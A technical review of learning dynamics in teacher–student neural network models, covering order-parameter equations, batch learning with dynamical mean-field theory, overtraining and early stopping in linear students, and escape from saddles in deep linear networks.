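# Gradient-Flow Learning in Teacher–Student Neural Networks: Analytic Results and Numerical Integration

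## Teachers, students, and the equations that track learning

A teacher–student model is a mathematical model of learning that contains two neural networks. The teacher has fixed weights and labels random inputs, and the student adjusts its weights to reproduce those labels. Because researchers know the teacher exactly, they can compute the student's generalisation error, which is its average error on new inputs, at every moment of training, whereas with real data they can only estimate it.

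Students usually learn by gradient descent, a long series of small weight changes, each in the direction that lowers the error fastest. As the size of the changes shrinks to zero, the weights follow a differential equation called gradient flow. For a student with N weights, this is a system of N coupled equations, and N can be in the thousands or millions. Teacher–student models are useful because, at large N, a few averages over the weights often determine the error, and these averages obey their own deterministic equations. Some of these equations can be solved exactly. Others have formulas only near special points or at late times, and many must be integrated numerically.

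### One teacher vector, one student vector

In the smallest model, the teacher and student each have a single vector of weights. The teacher's vector, B, has length 1, and the student's vector is J. An input ξ is a list of N independent numbers drawn from the standard normal distribution. Each network computes a weighted sum of the input, y = B·ξ for the teacher and x = J·ξ for the student, and passes it through an output function. A network is a perceptron, the simplest neural classifier, if it outputs only the sign of the sum, and linear if it outputs the sum itself.

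Two numbers describe how the student stands to the teacher:

R = J·B and Q = J·J.

R is the overlap between the two vectors, Q is the student's squared length, and R/√Q is the cosine of the angle between them. Physicists call such quantities order parameters. (Many papers give the vectors length √N and divide the inner products by N, which changes nothing of substance.)

The generalisation error depends on J only through R and Q. Both x and y are sums of independent Gaussian numbers, so together they follow a two-dimensional Gaussian distribution with mean zero. The variance of x is Q, the variance of y is 1, and their covariance is R. These three values fix the distribution, so any average over x and y is a function of R and Q. For linear networks with squared error, for example, the average of ½(x − y)² is ½(1 − 2R + Q). Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019) point out in *Generalisation dynamics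 of online learning in over-parameterised neural networks* that, at large N, these results also hold for non-Gaussian inputs with the same mean and variance, such as random strings of +1 and −1.

For two perceptrons the error has a geometric form, which Lucibello and Malatesta (2025), in *Statistical Mechanics of Artificial Neural Networks*, derive with a picture. Only the part of the input that lies in the plane of J and B affects the outputs, and its direction in that plane is uniformly random. Teacher and student disagree when the direction falls into one of two wedges between their decision boundaries. Each wedge is as wide as the angle θ between the vectors, so the probability of disagreement is 2θ/2π, or

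ε = arccos(R/√Q)/π.

A random student in high dimension is almost perpendicular to the teacher, with R of order 1/√N, and is wrong about half the time. The error falls slowly as the two vectors align. It is still 14% when the cosine of the angle between them is 0.9, and 4.5% when the cosine is 0.99.

### Learning curves without time

Theorists first studied this setup without modeling training over time. According to *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues, 2017), Elizabeth Gardner and Bernard Derrida introduced the perceptron version in 1989. The problem was to find the typical overlap with the teacher among the student weight vectors that agree with it on all P examples. The answer depends on P and the number of weights, N, only through the ratio α = P/N. Physicists found it with the replica method, a technique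 from the theory of disordered magnets, which they used to average the logarithm of the number (or volume) of these vectors.

Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, extended the approach to students that fit their examples imperfectly. A temperature sets how strongly the distribution favours a low training error. They concluded that the number of examples, P, must generally grow in proportion to N for the error to fall by a finite amount. In networks with continuous weights and smooth outputs, the error falls as an inverse power of P when P is large. Other networks can jump from poor to perfect generalisation.

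The standard example of such a jump is the perceptron whose weights can only be +1 or −1. In Lucibello and Malatesta's calculation, its error declines gradually as α increases, then drops discontinuously to zero at α ≈ 1.245. Exponentially many students fit the data below this threshold, while only the teacher does above it, as *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) also states, with the same threshold. Barbier and colleagues, who proved that the replica formulas for such curves are correct, give the threshold as 1.249. Even here, the calculation ends in two coupled equations for the overlap that have to be solved numerically. The method is still used for larger networks, and *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting* (2025) also ends with a numerical solution.

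These equilibrium curves do not show how a student reaches equilibrium. Between α ≈ 1.245 and α ≈ 1.492, the data suffice to identify the binary teacher, but a large-scale state of poor overlap remains locally stable. Whether a training procedure escapes this state depends on its dynamics.

In the 1990s researchers took up that question. Goldt and colleagues credit Wolfgang Kinzel with first realising that order parameters can also describe online learning, in which the student uses each example only once. Biehl and Schwarze extended the idea to a student with two hidden units. Saad and Solla's *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks* extended it to the committee machine, a two-layer network with any number of hidden units.

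### How an update becomes a differential equation

In online learning the student corrects its weights after each example by the rule

J → J + (η/N) F ξ,

where η is the learning rate and F is a number that depends on the example only through x and y. For gradient descent on the squared error of a linear student, F = y − x. For the perceptron rule, F is the correct label when the student errs and zero otherwise.

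Taking the inner product of this rule with B shows that R changes by (η/N)Fy. Taking the inner product of the new J with itself shows that Q changes by (2η/N)Fx + (η²/N²)F²(ξ·ξ). Since ξ·ξ is a sum of N squares that average 1 each, it is close to N, and the last term is about η²F²/N. This quadratic term has the same order in N as the linear one, so one must keep it. Cui, Mignacco and Mori (2026) make the same point in their derivation for a perceptron in *Towards optimal selection schedules for online active learning*.

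A single example thus moves R and Q by about 1/N. Now let α count the examples so far, divided by N, and consider a short stretch Δα. It contains NΔα examples. Their average effects add up to something proportional to Δα, while the random scatter around the average is of order √(Δα/N) and vanishes as N grows. Each example is new, so J is independent of the next ξ, and the Gaussian argument applies afresh at every step. The result is

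dR/dα = η⟨Fy⟩

dQ/dα = 2η⟨Fx⟩ + η²⟨F²⟩,

where the angle brackets denote averages over inputs. Since R and Q determine all three averages, the equations are closed: they involve no other unknown.

For the linear student they are easy to solve. The averages combine into a single equation for the error, dε/dα = −η(2 − η)ε, and so

ε(α) = ε(0) exp[−η(2 − η)α].

The η² term slows learning down, and for η above 2 the error grows instead of shrinking.

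If time is measured as t = ηα and η goes to zero at fixed t, the first-order terms stay the same, while the quadratic term becomes η⟨F²⟩ and vanishes. The dynamics are then gradient flow on the population risk, the loss averaged over all possible inputs. Reaching a given t takes tN/η examples, so a smaller η requires more data.

Dropping the term also removes some effects entirely. If the teacher's labels have noise of variance σ², the noise averages out of ⟨Fy⟩ and ⟨Fx⟩ but adds σ² to ⟨F²⟩. The linear student's error then settles at ησ²/(2(2 − η)), about 0.026 for η = 0.1 and σ = 1, whereas under gradient flow it goes to zero.

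The perceptron rule gives a sharper warning. In the gradient-flow limit this rule descends the average of |x| over misclassified inputs. With c for the cosine R/√Q, R grows at the rate (1 − c)/√(2π) and the student's length √Q shrinks at exactly the same rate, so the sum R + √Q never changes. That conserved quantity makes the problem solvable. Write G(ε) = ln tan(πε/2) + 1/(1 + cos πε), and let the subscript 0 mark starting values. Then

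t = √(π/2) (R₀ + √Q₀) [G(ε₀) − G(ε)].

A student of length 1 that starts perpendicular to the teacher reaches an error of 1% at t ≈ 5.8 and 0.1% at t ≈ 8.7. *Statistical Mechanical Analysis of the Dynamics of Learning in Perceptrons* gives the corresponding result for a student that trains on all possible inputs, and shows that at late times ε decays exponentially at the rate √(2/π)/(R₀ + √Q₀).

*Theory of Interacting Neural Networks* reports that when the same rule is run online at a fixed learning rate, the error falls only as α^(−1/3). The η² term alone causes this slower decay. As the error shrinks, the first-order part of dQ/dα shrinks like ε², but the η² term is proportional to ⟨F²⟩, the probability of a mistake, which shrinks like ε. However small η is, the η² term dominates once ε falls to the order of η/√Q. How small the learning rate must be for gradient flow to describe the learning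 therefore depends on how long one trains.

### Training repeatedly on the same examples

Batch learning reuses a fixed set of P examples. After the first pass, J depends on the training inputs, so the values of x on those inputs no longer follow the Gaussian distribution with variance Q, and the training error differs from the generalisation error. R and Q still determine the generalisation error, but they no longer determine their own rates of change, so their equations are no longer closed.

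For a linear student, the closure fails under gradient flow on a fixed data set. The weights obey dJ/dt = A(B − J), where A is the N×N matrix of products ξξᵀ averaged over the training inputs. The rate of change of R therefore contains a new quantity, B·AJ, whose own rate of change contains B·A²J, and so on without end. With fresh examples, A averages to the identity matrix, so B·AJ reduces to B·J and the equation for R closes.

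In a nonlinear network, the remedy is to keep track of the past. Suppose a training example produces a correction at time s, which pushes J along that example's input. At a later time t, the student's output on the same example still depends on that push, altered by the training in between. *Many-body approach to the dynamics of batch learning* identifies these correlations in time as the main difficulty of the subject. They are harmless when every example is fresh, because no example is used again. In *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, Montanari and Urbani (2025) call the first pass through the data Markovian, meaning that the present state is enough to predict the next.

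Dynamical mean-field theory (DMFT) handles the echoes with functions of two times. A correlation function measures how the student's deviation from the teacher at time t correlates with its deviation at time s. A response function measures how much a small push at time s changes the weights at time t. *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2025) derives a version for gradient flow in which these deterministic functions accompany a random process for one representative weight, which stands in for the N interacting weights. The process depends on a random force and a memory of its own past, and the two functions set the statistics of both. Averages over the process must in turn reproduce the two functions, which closes the system. Training and test errors then follow from the functions. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, present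 DMFT as a way to follow networks whose internal features change during training, a change that fixed-kernel theories leave out.

Batch learning also differs from online learning in averaging over the whole data set before each step, but this difference does not matter for gradient flow. *Supervised Learning with Restricted Training Sets* argues that at small learning rates, averaging over the set and drawing single examples from it should produce the same flow, and *Dynamics of Learning with Restricted Training Sets I* recovers the batch equations as the leading order in η of the single-example equations. At larger rates the two methods differ, because each single-example step gives one example what *Dynamical and Stationary Properties of On-line Learning from Finite Training Sets* calls a "giant boost". Under gradient flow, the remaining difference between batch and online learning is the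 reuse of data, whose effect fades as P/N grows and A approaches the identity.

### Four meanings of "analytic"

Papers in this field use "analytic" for results of very different strength, most often for closed equations. Saad and Solla announce an analytic solution for two-layer networks, but they derive an exact, closed set of differential equations for the overlaps and integrate it numerically. *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning* (2025) calls its system closed-form, although some of the averages in it may have to be estimated from random draws (Monte Carlo sampling). In *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), Patel, Confavreux and colleagues call their model "analytically tractable", but its equations do not close exactly. The derivation produces an infinite hierarchy of overlaps, which they truncate at four by an approximation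 and check against simulations.

A formula for the whole trajectory is much rarer. The linear student's exponential and the perceptron's expression for t are two examples. Such a formula shows how the trajectory depends on every parameter. In the perceptron's case, training time from a perpendicular start is proportional to the student's initial length, which a single computed curve could not establish.

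Asymptotic results are more common. They include the exponential tail of the perceptron rule, the α^(−1/3) law, and formulas for the position of a fixed point, where the overlaps stop changing. These results can be long. When Goldt and colleagues expanded the final error of a two-layer student for weak label noise, the full expression took more than two pages. A late-time law alone also doesn't determine when it starts to apply.

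It is possible to prove that the equations describe the network even when no one can solve them. Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, proved this for online learning. Up to any fixed time T, the expected distance between the network's overlaps and the solution of the equations is at most C(T)/√N, where C(T) does not depend on N. Their theorem requires Gaussian inputs and a bounded activation function with bounded derivatives, which excludes linear units and the widely used ReLU. It also does not cover training times that grow with N. For batch learning, Montanari and Urbani use DMFT equations that are exact for a Gaussian approximation of the network, and they cite other work that proves DMFT equations without that approximation.

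### Integrating the equations and simulating the network

To integrate closed equations, one fixes the parameters (learning rate, noise level, output function), chooses starting values for the overlaps, and picks a step size. Euler's method, the simplest, multiplies the current rates of change by the step Δα, adds the result to R and Q, and repeats. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026) uses Euler's method and lists the step size separately from the learning rate η. The two differ because changing η changes the model, while reducing Δα should leave the curve unchanged. If the curve moves, the step was too coarse. Numerical error can also push the overlaps to values that no pair of vectors could have, such as R² greater than Q, so the distillation paper clips them where necessary.

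In the limit of infinite N, a random student has overlap R = 0 exactly, and in many models the equations never leave that point. One then has to set a small positive starting value by hand, and the length of the initial delay depends on it. Saad and Solla drew their starting overlaps from between 0 and 10⁻¹². Random vectors have overlaps of order 1/√N, so an overlap of 10⁻¹² would be typical of a network with about 10²⁴ inputs. *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (2026) avoids this mismatch by starting the equations and ten simulated networks with N = 10,000 from the same random overlaps.

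A simulation builds the network itself, drawing N weights and feeding in one example after another. When Cui and colleagues simulate a perceptron with 1,000 inputs up to α = 20, the run processes 20,000 examples of 1,000 numbers each. Integrating their equations means tracking only two numbers, and the amount of computation does not depend on N. The equations already match a single run at this size. This agreement supports the derivation, which integration alone cannot do because a computer will integrate wrong equations just as smoothly. When the simulated and integrated curves disagree, N may be too small, the integration step too coarse, or the closure false.

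The two-time equations of DMFT take far more computation to integrate, because each step needs sums over the whole history and the total computation typically grows as the cube of the number of steps, according to *DYNAMITE* (2026). In either case, one integration gives one curve, for one set of parameters and one starting point. Finding how the delay or the final error depends on η requires repeating the integration for many values of η and fitting a law to the results.

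## A linear student trained on a fixed data set

When a linear student reuses its examples, the equations for R and Q do not close, but the whole learning curve still has a formula. We can find it by following each direction in weight space separately, then averaging over them. Advani and Saxe (2017) derived the formula for a teacher with noisy labels in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, and Advani, Saxe and Sompolinsky (2020) published an extended version under the same title.

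Label noise matters more here than in online learning, where it averages out at a vanishing learning rate. The noise in a fixed data set is also fixed, so a student that trains for long enough fits it. As a result, the error on new inputs can fall at first and then rise, an effect called overtraining.

### One direction at a time

Let the teacher's weights B be independent random numbers with mean zero and variance S, and let each label be B·ξ plus noise ε of variance σ². The ratio S/σ² is the signal-to-noise ratio, or SNR. Advani and Saxe give each input component variance 1/N, so an input has length close to 1 and the noiseless label has variance S. Gradient flow on the squared training error is then

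τ dJ/dt = C(B − J) + Σεξ,

where τ is a time constant inversely proportional to the learning rate, the sum runs over the P training examples, and C is the sum of the matrices ξξᵀ. In these units C is α times the matrix A of the previous section, with α = P/N.

The N equations separate in the coordinates of C's eigenvectors. Take one eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, and let b and j be the components of B and J along it. The eigenvalue is the sum of the squared components of the training inputs in that direction, so it measures how much the data vary there. The noise enters as a sum of P noise values weighted by those same components, and therefore has variance σ²λ. With ζ for a random number of variance σ²,

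τ dj/dt = λ(b − j) + √λ ζ.

No other component of J appears in this equation. For a student that starts from zero weights, the solution is

b − j = b exp(−λt/τ) − (ζ/√λ)[1 − exp(−λt/τ)].

Squaring this and averaging over teachers and noise gives the direction's contribution to the generalisation error:

S exp(−2λt/τ) + (σ²/λ)[1 − exp(−λt/τ)]².

The decaying part is what the student has not yet learned about the teacher, and the growing part is the noise it has fitted. E_g(t), the mean squared error on new noisy labels, is this expression averaged over all N directions, plus σ². The σ² term is the variance of the noise in the new labels, which no student can predict.

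A direction with a small eigenvalue is slow to learn, because both exponentials contain λt. It also overfits the most, since its fitted noise eventually reaches σ²/λ. The training inputs hardly vary along such a direction, so the student needs a large weight there to reproduce even a little label noise. New inputs vary along it as much as along any other, so the large weight causes large errors on them.

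If λ is exactly zero, the component never changes. Advani and Saxe call the directions with λ = 0 the frozen subspace. Individual weights usually all change during training, so the frozen directions are visible only in the rotated coordinates. A frozen direction adds no fitted noise, but its component keeps its initial value.

### The distribution of eigenvalues

The data now affect the error only through the eigenvalues of C. When N and P are large, these follow a known distribution, the Marchenko–Pastur law. Its density is

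ρ(λ) = √[(λ₊ − λ)(λ − λ₋)] / (2πλ), with λ± = (√α ± 1)²,

for λ between λ₋ and λ₊. If α is below 1, a further fraction 1 − α of the eigenvalues is exactly zero, because P inputs can span only P of the N directions. Integrating a single direction's error against this distribution gives E_g(t) for any α, SNR and time. Gaussian inputs are not essential. The law also holds for other independent input components without heavy tails, although Advani and colleagues warn that strongly correlated inputs can deviate from it substantially.

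The smallest nonzero eigenvalue is 0.086 at α = 1/2 and 0.17 at α = 2. At α = 1 the gap between zero and the nonzero eigenvalues closes, and the eigenvalue density grows like 1/(π√λ) as λ approaches zero. Many directions then have tiny but nonzero eigenvalues, which is the worst case for overtraining. Advani and Saxe simulated networks with N = 300 and an SNR of 5 at these three values of α, and the training and generalisation curves agreed with the formulas.

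At infinite time the integral has a simple value. For a student that starts from zero weights, the final error is

S(1 − α) + σ²/(1 − α) for α < 1, and

σ²α/(α − 1) for α > 1.

With σ² = 1 and S = 5, an untrained student has an error of 6. As α increases, the final error falls to about 4.5 at α = 0.55, diverges at α = 1, and then falls to 2 at α = 2. This is double descent in its simplest form. Between α = 0.55 and 1, more data make the fully trained student worse. At α = 0.9 its error is 10.5, well above the untrained student's.

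Initial weights of variance S₀ add S₀(1 − α) to the final error when α is below 1, and nothing when α is above 1. The added error remains because training does not change the weights in the frozen subspace, so Advani and Saxe recommend small initial weights for networks with more parameters than examples.

Much of this solution appeared earlier in *Dynamics of Generalization in Linear Perceptrons*, where Krogh and Hertz combined the same exponentials with the same eigenvalue density for a teacher without label noise. The generalisation error, as a fraction of its starting value, falls to 1 − α when α < 1 and to zero when α > 1. The smallest nonzero eigenvalue sets the relaxation time, τ/(√α − 1)², which is about 6τ at α = 2 and about 420τ at α = 1.1. Exactly at α = 1, the error falls only as t^(−1/2). Krogh and Hertz derived these rates from the integral but computed the full error curves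 numerically. In *Generalization in a linear perceptron in the presence of noise*, Krogh and Hertz (1992) added noise to the teacher's labels and found that the generalisation error starts to rise after a finite training time.

### When to stop

For a single direction, setting the derivative of the error to zero gives the best time to stop:

t* = (τ/λ) ln(1 + λ·SNR).

The error at the best stopping time t* is S/(1 + λ·SNR). With a noise variance of 1 and an SNR of 5, S = 5. For a direction with λ = 1, t* ≈ 1.79τ and the error is 0.83, compared with 1 after endless training. For λ = 0.1, t* is 4.05τ and the error is 3.33, compared with 10 after endless training. Early stopping matters far more for the weak direction, whose error would otherwise rise to twice its initial value of 5.

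However, all directions in a network must stop training at the same time. If half of them had λ = 1 and half had λ = 0.1, the best common stopping time would be about 3.8τ, which is late for the strong directions and slightly early for the weak ones. The error from these directions would then be 3% higher than if each had stopped at its own t*. Even with two eigenvalues, finding this time requires solving an equation numerically, as Advani and colleagues do for the full Marchenko–Pastur spectrum.

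The usual alternative to early stopping is ridge regression, also called L2 regularisation, which adds a penalty proportional to the squared length of J. In this model the best penalty strength is 1/SNR. It gives each direction an error of S/(1 + λ·SNR), exactly what separate stopping times would achieve. If weights, noise and inputs are all Gaussian, no algorithm can do better. The penalty removes the peak at α = 1 completely, as the formulas show for σ² = 1 and S = 5:

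| P/N | Error after endless training | Error with the best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| 0.9 | 10.5 | 3.0 |
| 1 | infinite | 2.8 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.7 |

Early stopping with a single common time comes within 3% of the right-hand column at this SNR, with the largest difference near α = 1. This holds only for small initial weights, because a student that stops early keeps more of them. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) proves more generally that, for any input features, the risk of gradient flow at time t is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression with penalty 1/t.

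In the formula for t*, the best stopping time grows only logarithmically with the SNR. Advani and Saxe used the formula as an approximation for whole networks, but noted that it is least accurate near α = 1, where the eigenvalues are most spread out. For a large SNR, the smallest eigenvalues dominate there, so the error can be worked out by hand. The unlearned part falls as 0.40 S/√(t/τ), while the fitted noise grows as 0.66 σ²√(t/τ). Their sum is smallest at t ≈ 0.60·SNR·τ, so the best time grows in proportion to the SNR rather than its logarithm. The excess error at that time is 2.7% higher than with the best ridge penalty.

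The training error falls throughout training, so it can't be used to decide when to stop. Noisy labels take only slightly longer to memorise than clean ones. When α is below 1, the time to reach a given small training error grows with the logarithm of the noise variance. Advani and Saxe connect this with experiments in which deep networks fitted random labels almost as quickly as real ones.

### Nonlinear students and handwritten digits

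To find out how much of this depends on linearity, Advani and Saxe simulated students with a hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The teacher had 15 inputs and 30 ReLU units, and it labelled 300 examples at an SNR of 1. The students had between 1 and 16,326 hidden units. Advani and Saxe kept the students' first-layer weights fixed at random values and trained only the output weights.

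Overtraining was again worst when the number of trained weights was close to the number of examples, which occurred at about 300 hidden units. The small eigenvalues of the hidden-layer activity roughly followed a rescaled Marchenko–Pastur law, so the linear explanation applies at least approximately. The largest student had the lowest error with early stopping, but after much longer training the best student had only about 60 hidden units.

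Without early stopping, whether larger students still generalise better depends on the noise. With almost clean labels (an SNR of 10), the largest network generalised best even when trained to the end. At an SNR of 0.01, smaller networks did better. Advani and colleagues explain part of this by splitting the error of such students late in training into three parts: the error that would remain with the best possible output weights, the error due to the student's frozen directions, and the error from overfitting. Anything the student's features cannot represent acts much like label noise, so a student can overtrain even if the teacher's labels are noiseless.

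When both layers were trained, the peak moved to the point where the total number of weights in both layers matched the number of examples. Contrary to prediction, the error at the peak levelled off instead of diverging. The largest networks, including one with 34,430 hidden units, still generalised well with early stopping.

Finally, they trained two-layer networks to tell 7s from 9s in 1,024 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Larger networks again performed better, and the largest was still the best at the end of training. The evidence for a peak is weaker here. These runs lasted 5,000 passes through the data, against 75,000 to 150,000 in the other experiments, and the largest network had a size of only 1,740.

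### Exact curves for random features and kernels

*Model, sample, and epoch-wise descents* (Bodin and Macris, 2021) derives formulas for the training and test errors of a student with a fixed random first layer. The teacher is linear, with d inputs and label noise, and the student has N random nonlinear features. In high dimensions, each feature behaves like a linear function of the input plus independent Gaussian noise. This reduces the problem to ten algebraic equations, which determine several spectral densities. The errors are one- and two-dimensional integrals over these densities.

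A computer still has to evaluate the result, but it doesn't have to step through time. Time appears only inside exponentials, as it does in the simpler linear formula, so the error at t = 10¹⁰ takes no longer to compute than the error at t = 1. Bodin and Macris contrast this with DMFT, whose equations usually require a fully numerical solution. They assume without proof that certain random quantities approach fixed values as the system grows, but simulations support the resulting curves.

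The curves show how double descent develops during training. When the number of features is close to the number of examples, the test error first dips, roughly between t = 1 and t = 10, and later grows into a spike. For some activation functions there is another spike where the number of examples equals d, and it seems to appear earlier than the spike at N. With strong noise, large initial weights and twice as many features as examples, the error can also rise and fall again within a single training run. This second descent takes exponentially longer to appear, so it is visible only on a logarithmic time axis.

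Overtraining can have more severe effects when input variances are unequal. *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow* (Coeurdoux, Ferré and Bouchaud, 2026) studies a linear student whose weights form a matrix and whose teacher is a single direction hidden in that matrix. The teacher is detectable when one eigenvalue of the symmetrised weight matrix stands apart from the rest. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, the teacher stays detectable once it becomes so. If half of the directions have much lower variance than the others, the teacher becomes detectable early through the high-variance directions, but noise that slowly builds up in the low-variance directions can hide it again. The equations for this period of detectability are explicit, but the best stopping time within it has to be found numerically. It remains a conjecture that every case follows one of three patterns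 (never detectable, detectable for good, or detectable for a limited time).

*When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) shows that fitting all the noise need not be harmful in kernel methods, which amount to linear regression on a fixed, usually very large, set of features. In the paper's model, a fraction of the training labels is random, and the rest follow the sign of a linear teacher. In high dimensions, the nonlinear part of the kernel adds the same constant to every eigenvalue of its linear part. The student can use this extra capacity to fit individual labels while barely changing its predictions elsewhere.

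Let κ be the added constant divided by the strength of the linear part. Their formulas show that, at the end of training, the student has learned a direction with input eigenvalue λ up to the factor λ/(λ + κ), the same shrinkage that a ridge penalty of strength κ would produce. It reproduces every training label, including the random ones, but classifies new inputs like a penalised linear student. If κ is too small, the final shrinkage is too weak and stopping early lowers the error. If κ is too large, the error falls throughout training but finishes higher than it would with a smaller κ. At the best value in between, about 1.45 when a fifth of the labels are random, the fully trained student has a lower error than any student in the family can reach by stopping early.

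Boncoraglio and Zdeborová wanted to explain an experiment with real images. They trained networks on 5,600 pictures of cats and dogs with correct labels and 1,400 pictures of cars with random ones. Smaller and shallower networks got worse at telling cats from dogs as they memorised the cars, while larger, deeper ones hardly got worse. The kernel model shows that it is possible to memorise random labels with little loss of accuracy, but its features are fixed, so it cannot explain how a deep network would learn suitable features. In the shallow networks where theorists have tracked feature learning on noisy labels, including the one Montanari and Urbani studied, fitting the noise eventually raises the error.

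## Deep linear networks and escape from small initial weights

A deep linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices, with no nonlinear function between them. With two matrices and input ξ, the output is W₂W₁ξ, which the single matrix W₂W₁ could also compute. Training the two matrices is very different from training the single one, because the gradient for each contains the other, which makes the weight equations nonlinear. A student with small initial weights learns almost nothing for a long time and then improves abruptly. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, found conditions under which these equations have an exact solution.

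### One mode in two layers

Suppose the inputs are whitened, meaning their components are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Learning then depends on the data only through the input-output correlation matrix, which is the teacher's weight matrix when the labels are noiseless. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into modes. Each mode links one direction in input space to one direction in output space, with a strength s called its singular value.

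If the student's layers start out aligned with these modes, each mode evolves independently. Let a be the mode's weight in the first layer and b its weight in the second. Gradient flow gives

τ da/dt = b(s − ab) and τ db/dt = a(s − ab),

where τ is again inversely proportional to the learning rate. The product u = ab measures how much of the mode the student has learned, and it obeys τ du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u). The difference a² − b² never changes, because a² and b² grow at the same rate. In balanced layers a equals b, so a² + b² = 2u and

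τ du/dt = 2u(s − u).

This is the logistic equation, familiar as a model of population growth. Its solution is an S-shaped curve,

u(t) = s / [1 + (s/u₀ − 1) exp(−2st/τ)],

where u₀ is the starting value. For s = 1 and u₀ = 0.001, the student has learned half the mode at (τ/2) ln 999, or about 3.45τ. It needs 2.35τ to learn the first 10%, and another 2.2τ to get from 10% to 90%. A start at u₀ = 10⁻⁶ moves the halfway point to 6.9τ, but the rise from 10% to 90% still takes 2.2τ.

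Stronger modes rise earlier. With u₀ = 0.001, a mode of strength 0.5 reaches its halfway point at 6.2τ, almost twice as late as one of strength 1. In a single-layer student with whitened inputs, u would obey τ du/dt = s − u, and every mode would be half learned after about 0.7τ, whatever its strength. In a two-layer student, the error therefore falls in steps when the teacher's modes differ in strength.

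Saxe and colleagues compared the formula with a linear network of 32 hidden units that started from small random weights, which are not exactly aligned or balanced. The formula was a good approximation, although the simulated modes rose somewhat later than it predicted. They found similar behavior in a network of tanh units but warned that this probably depends on the task.

### The escape time as an integral

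Now let the student have L weight matrices, all carrying the mode with the same weight a. In units where τ = 1,

da/dt = a^(L−1)(s − a^L).

The point a = 0 is a saddle: the gradient vanishes there, but the error can still fall. While a is small, the bracket is close to s, so the time to grow from a₀ to order one is the integral of da/(s a^(L−1)). This is about

(1/s) ln(1/a₀) for L = 2, and

1/[s(L − 2)a₀^(L−2)] for L ≥ 3.

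For s = 1, the escape times are:

| Weight matrices | Start at a₀ = 0.01 | Start at a₀ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 100 | 200 |
| 4 | 5,000 | 20,000 |

With two matrices, a grows at a rate proportional to itself, so the escape is exponential. With more than two, the relative growth rate s·a^(L−2) is tiny at first and increases only as a grows. The four-layer student starting from a = 0.01 takes about 4,999 time units to learn the first 10% of the mode and another 1.8 to go from 10% to 90%.

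Numerical integration would reproduce any entry in the table, but a single run cannot show how the escape time depends on a₀. An escape time of 100 from a₀ = 0.01 fits 1/a₀, 10/√a₀ and 21.7 ln(1/a₀) equally well. A second run from a₀ = 0.005 would distinguish them, since they predict 200, 141 and 115. Further runs would still test the formula only over the range of a₀ they cover, and for L = 4 reducing a₀ tenfold makes the escape take a hundred times as long. Evaluating the integral analytically gives the dependence on a₀, s and L together.

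Gradient flow can also give a misleading picture of how depth affects learning time. If the starting product u₀ is the same at every depth, the equation for u = a^L becomes τ du/dt = L u^(2−2/L)(s − u), and the factor L drives the learning time towards zero as L grows. Real training takes finite steps, however, and Saxe and colleagues estimated that the best learning rate falls as 1/L. With this correction, the learning time approaches a finite limit, though it can still be long. For s = 1 and u₀ = 0.001, by their formulas, u reaches s/2 about 145 times later in this limit than with two matrices. In their experiments on MNIST, learning times levelled off in networks with up to 100 layers of units.

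### Relaxing the assumptions

The S-shaped formula requires whitened inputs, aligned modes and balanced layers. *Neural networks* (2023), a review, therefore overstates these results when it presents them as exact solutions for linear networks of any depth and data of any structure.

Balance is the easiest of these to relax. If c is the constant difference a² − b², the equation for a single mode becomes

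τ du/dt = √(c² + 4u²)(s − u).

When c is much larger than s, the square root hardly changes, and u approaches s exponentially with no plateau. The layer with larger weights stays almost fixed while the other learns (the lazy regime). When c is zero, u follows the S-shaped curve again, and both layers change substantially (the rich regime). Layers with unequal initial weights can therefore remove the plateau even if the student's initial output is close to zero.

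*From Lazy to Rich* (Dominé, Anguita and colleagues, 2024) solves the two-layer equations across this whole range without requiring aligned modes. The solution requires W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ to start as a multiple of the identity matrix, which is approximately true of wide networks with a standard random initialisation. It builds on exact solutions by Fukumizu (1998) and by Braun and colleagues (2022), which required this difference to be zero. All three solutions come from a matrix version of the logistic equation. The 2024 solution still assumes whitened inputs and a hidden layer exactly as wide as the smaller of the input and output layers.

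The assumption of whitened inputs is harder to relax. Saxe and colleagues' formula holds for unequal input variances only when the principal components of the inputs align with the input directions of the teacher's modes, because otherwise the modes interact.

### Generalisation from noisy labels

*An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning* (Lampinen and Ganguli, 2018) uses the S-shaped curves to calculate the error on new inputs. The teacher has a few modes and noisy labels. The training inputs are orthonormal, and there are as many of them as input dimensions. The student therefore learns from the teacher's matrix plus a matrix of noise.

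When these matrices are large, random matrix theory describes how much of the teacher survives in the sum. Let A be the number of outputs divided by the number of inputs, and measure strengths in units of the noise. The noise alone has singular values up to 1 + √A. A teacher mode weaker than A^(1/4) disappears in it completely. A stronger mode, of strength s̄, stands out from the noise with the inflated strength

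ŝ = √[(1 + s̄²)(A + s̄²)]/s̄,

and its directions in the data match the teacher's only partly.

One example has 100 inputs and 50 outputs, as in their simulations, and a teacher with one mode of strength 3. The detection threshold is 0.84, noise modes have strengths up to 1.71, and the teacher's mode appears in the data with strength 3.25. A student whose modes all start at 0.001 learns half of the teacher's mode by 1.24τ and half of the strongest noise mode by 2.18τ. Stopping at about 1.5τ reduces the error to 16% of the untrained student's, if we ignore the small amount of noise learned by then. If training continues indefinitely, the student fits all the noise and its error rises to 5.6 times the untrained student's.

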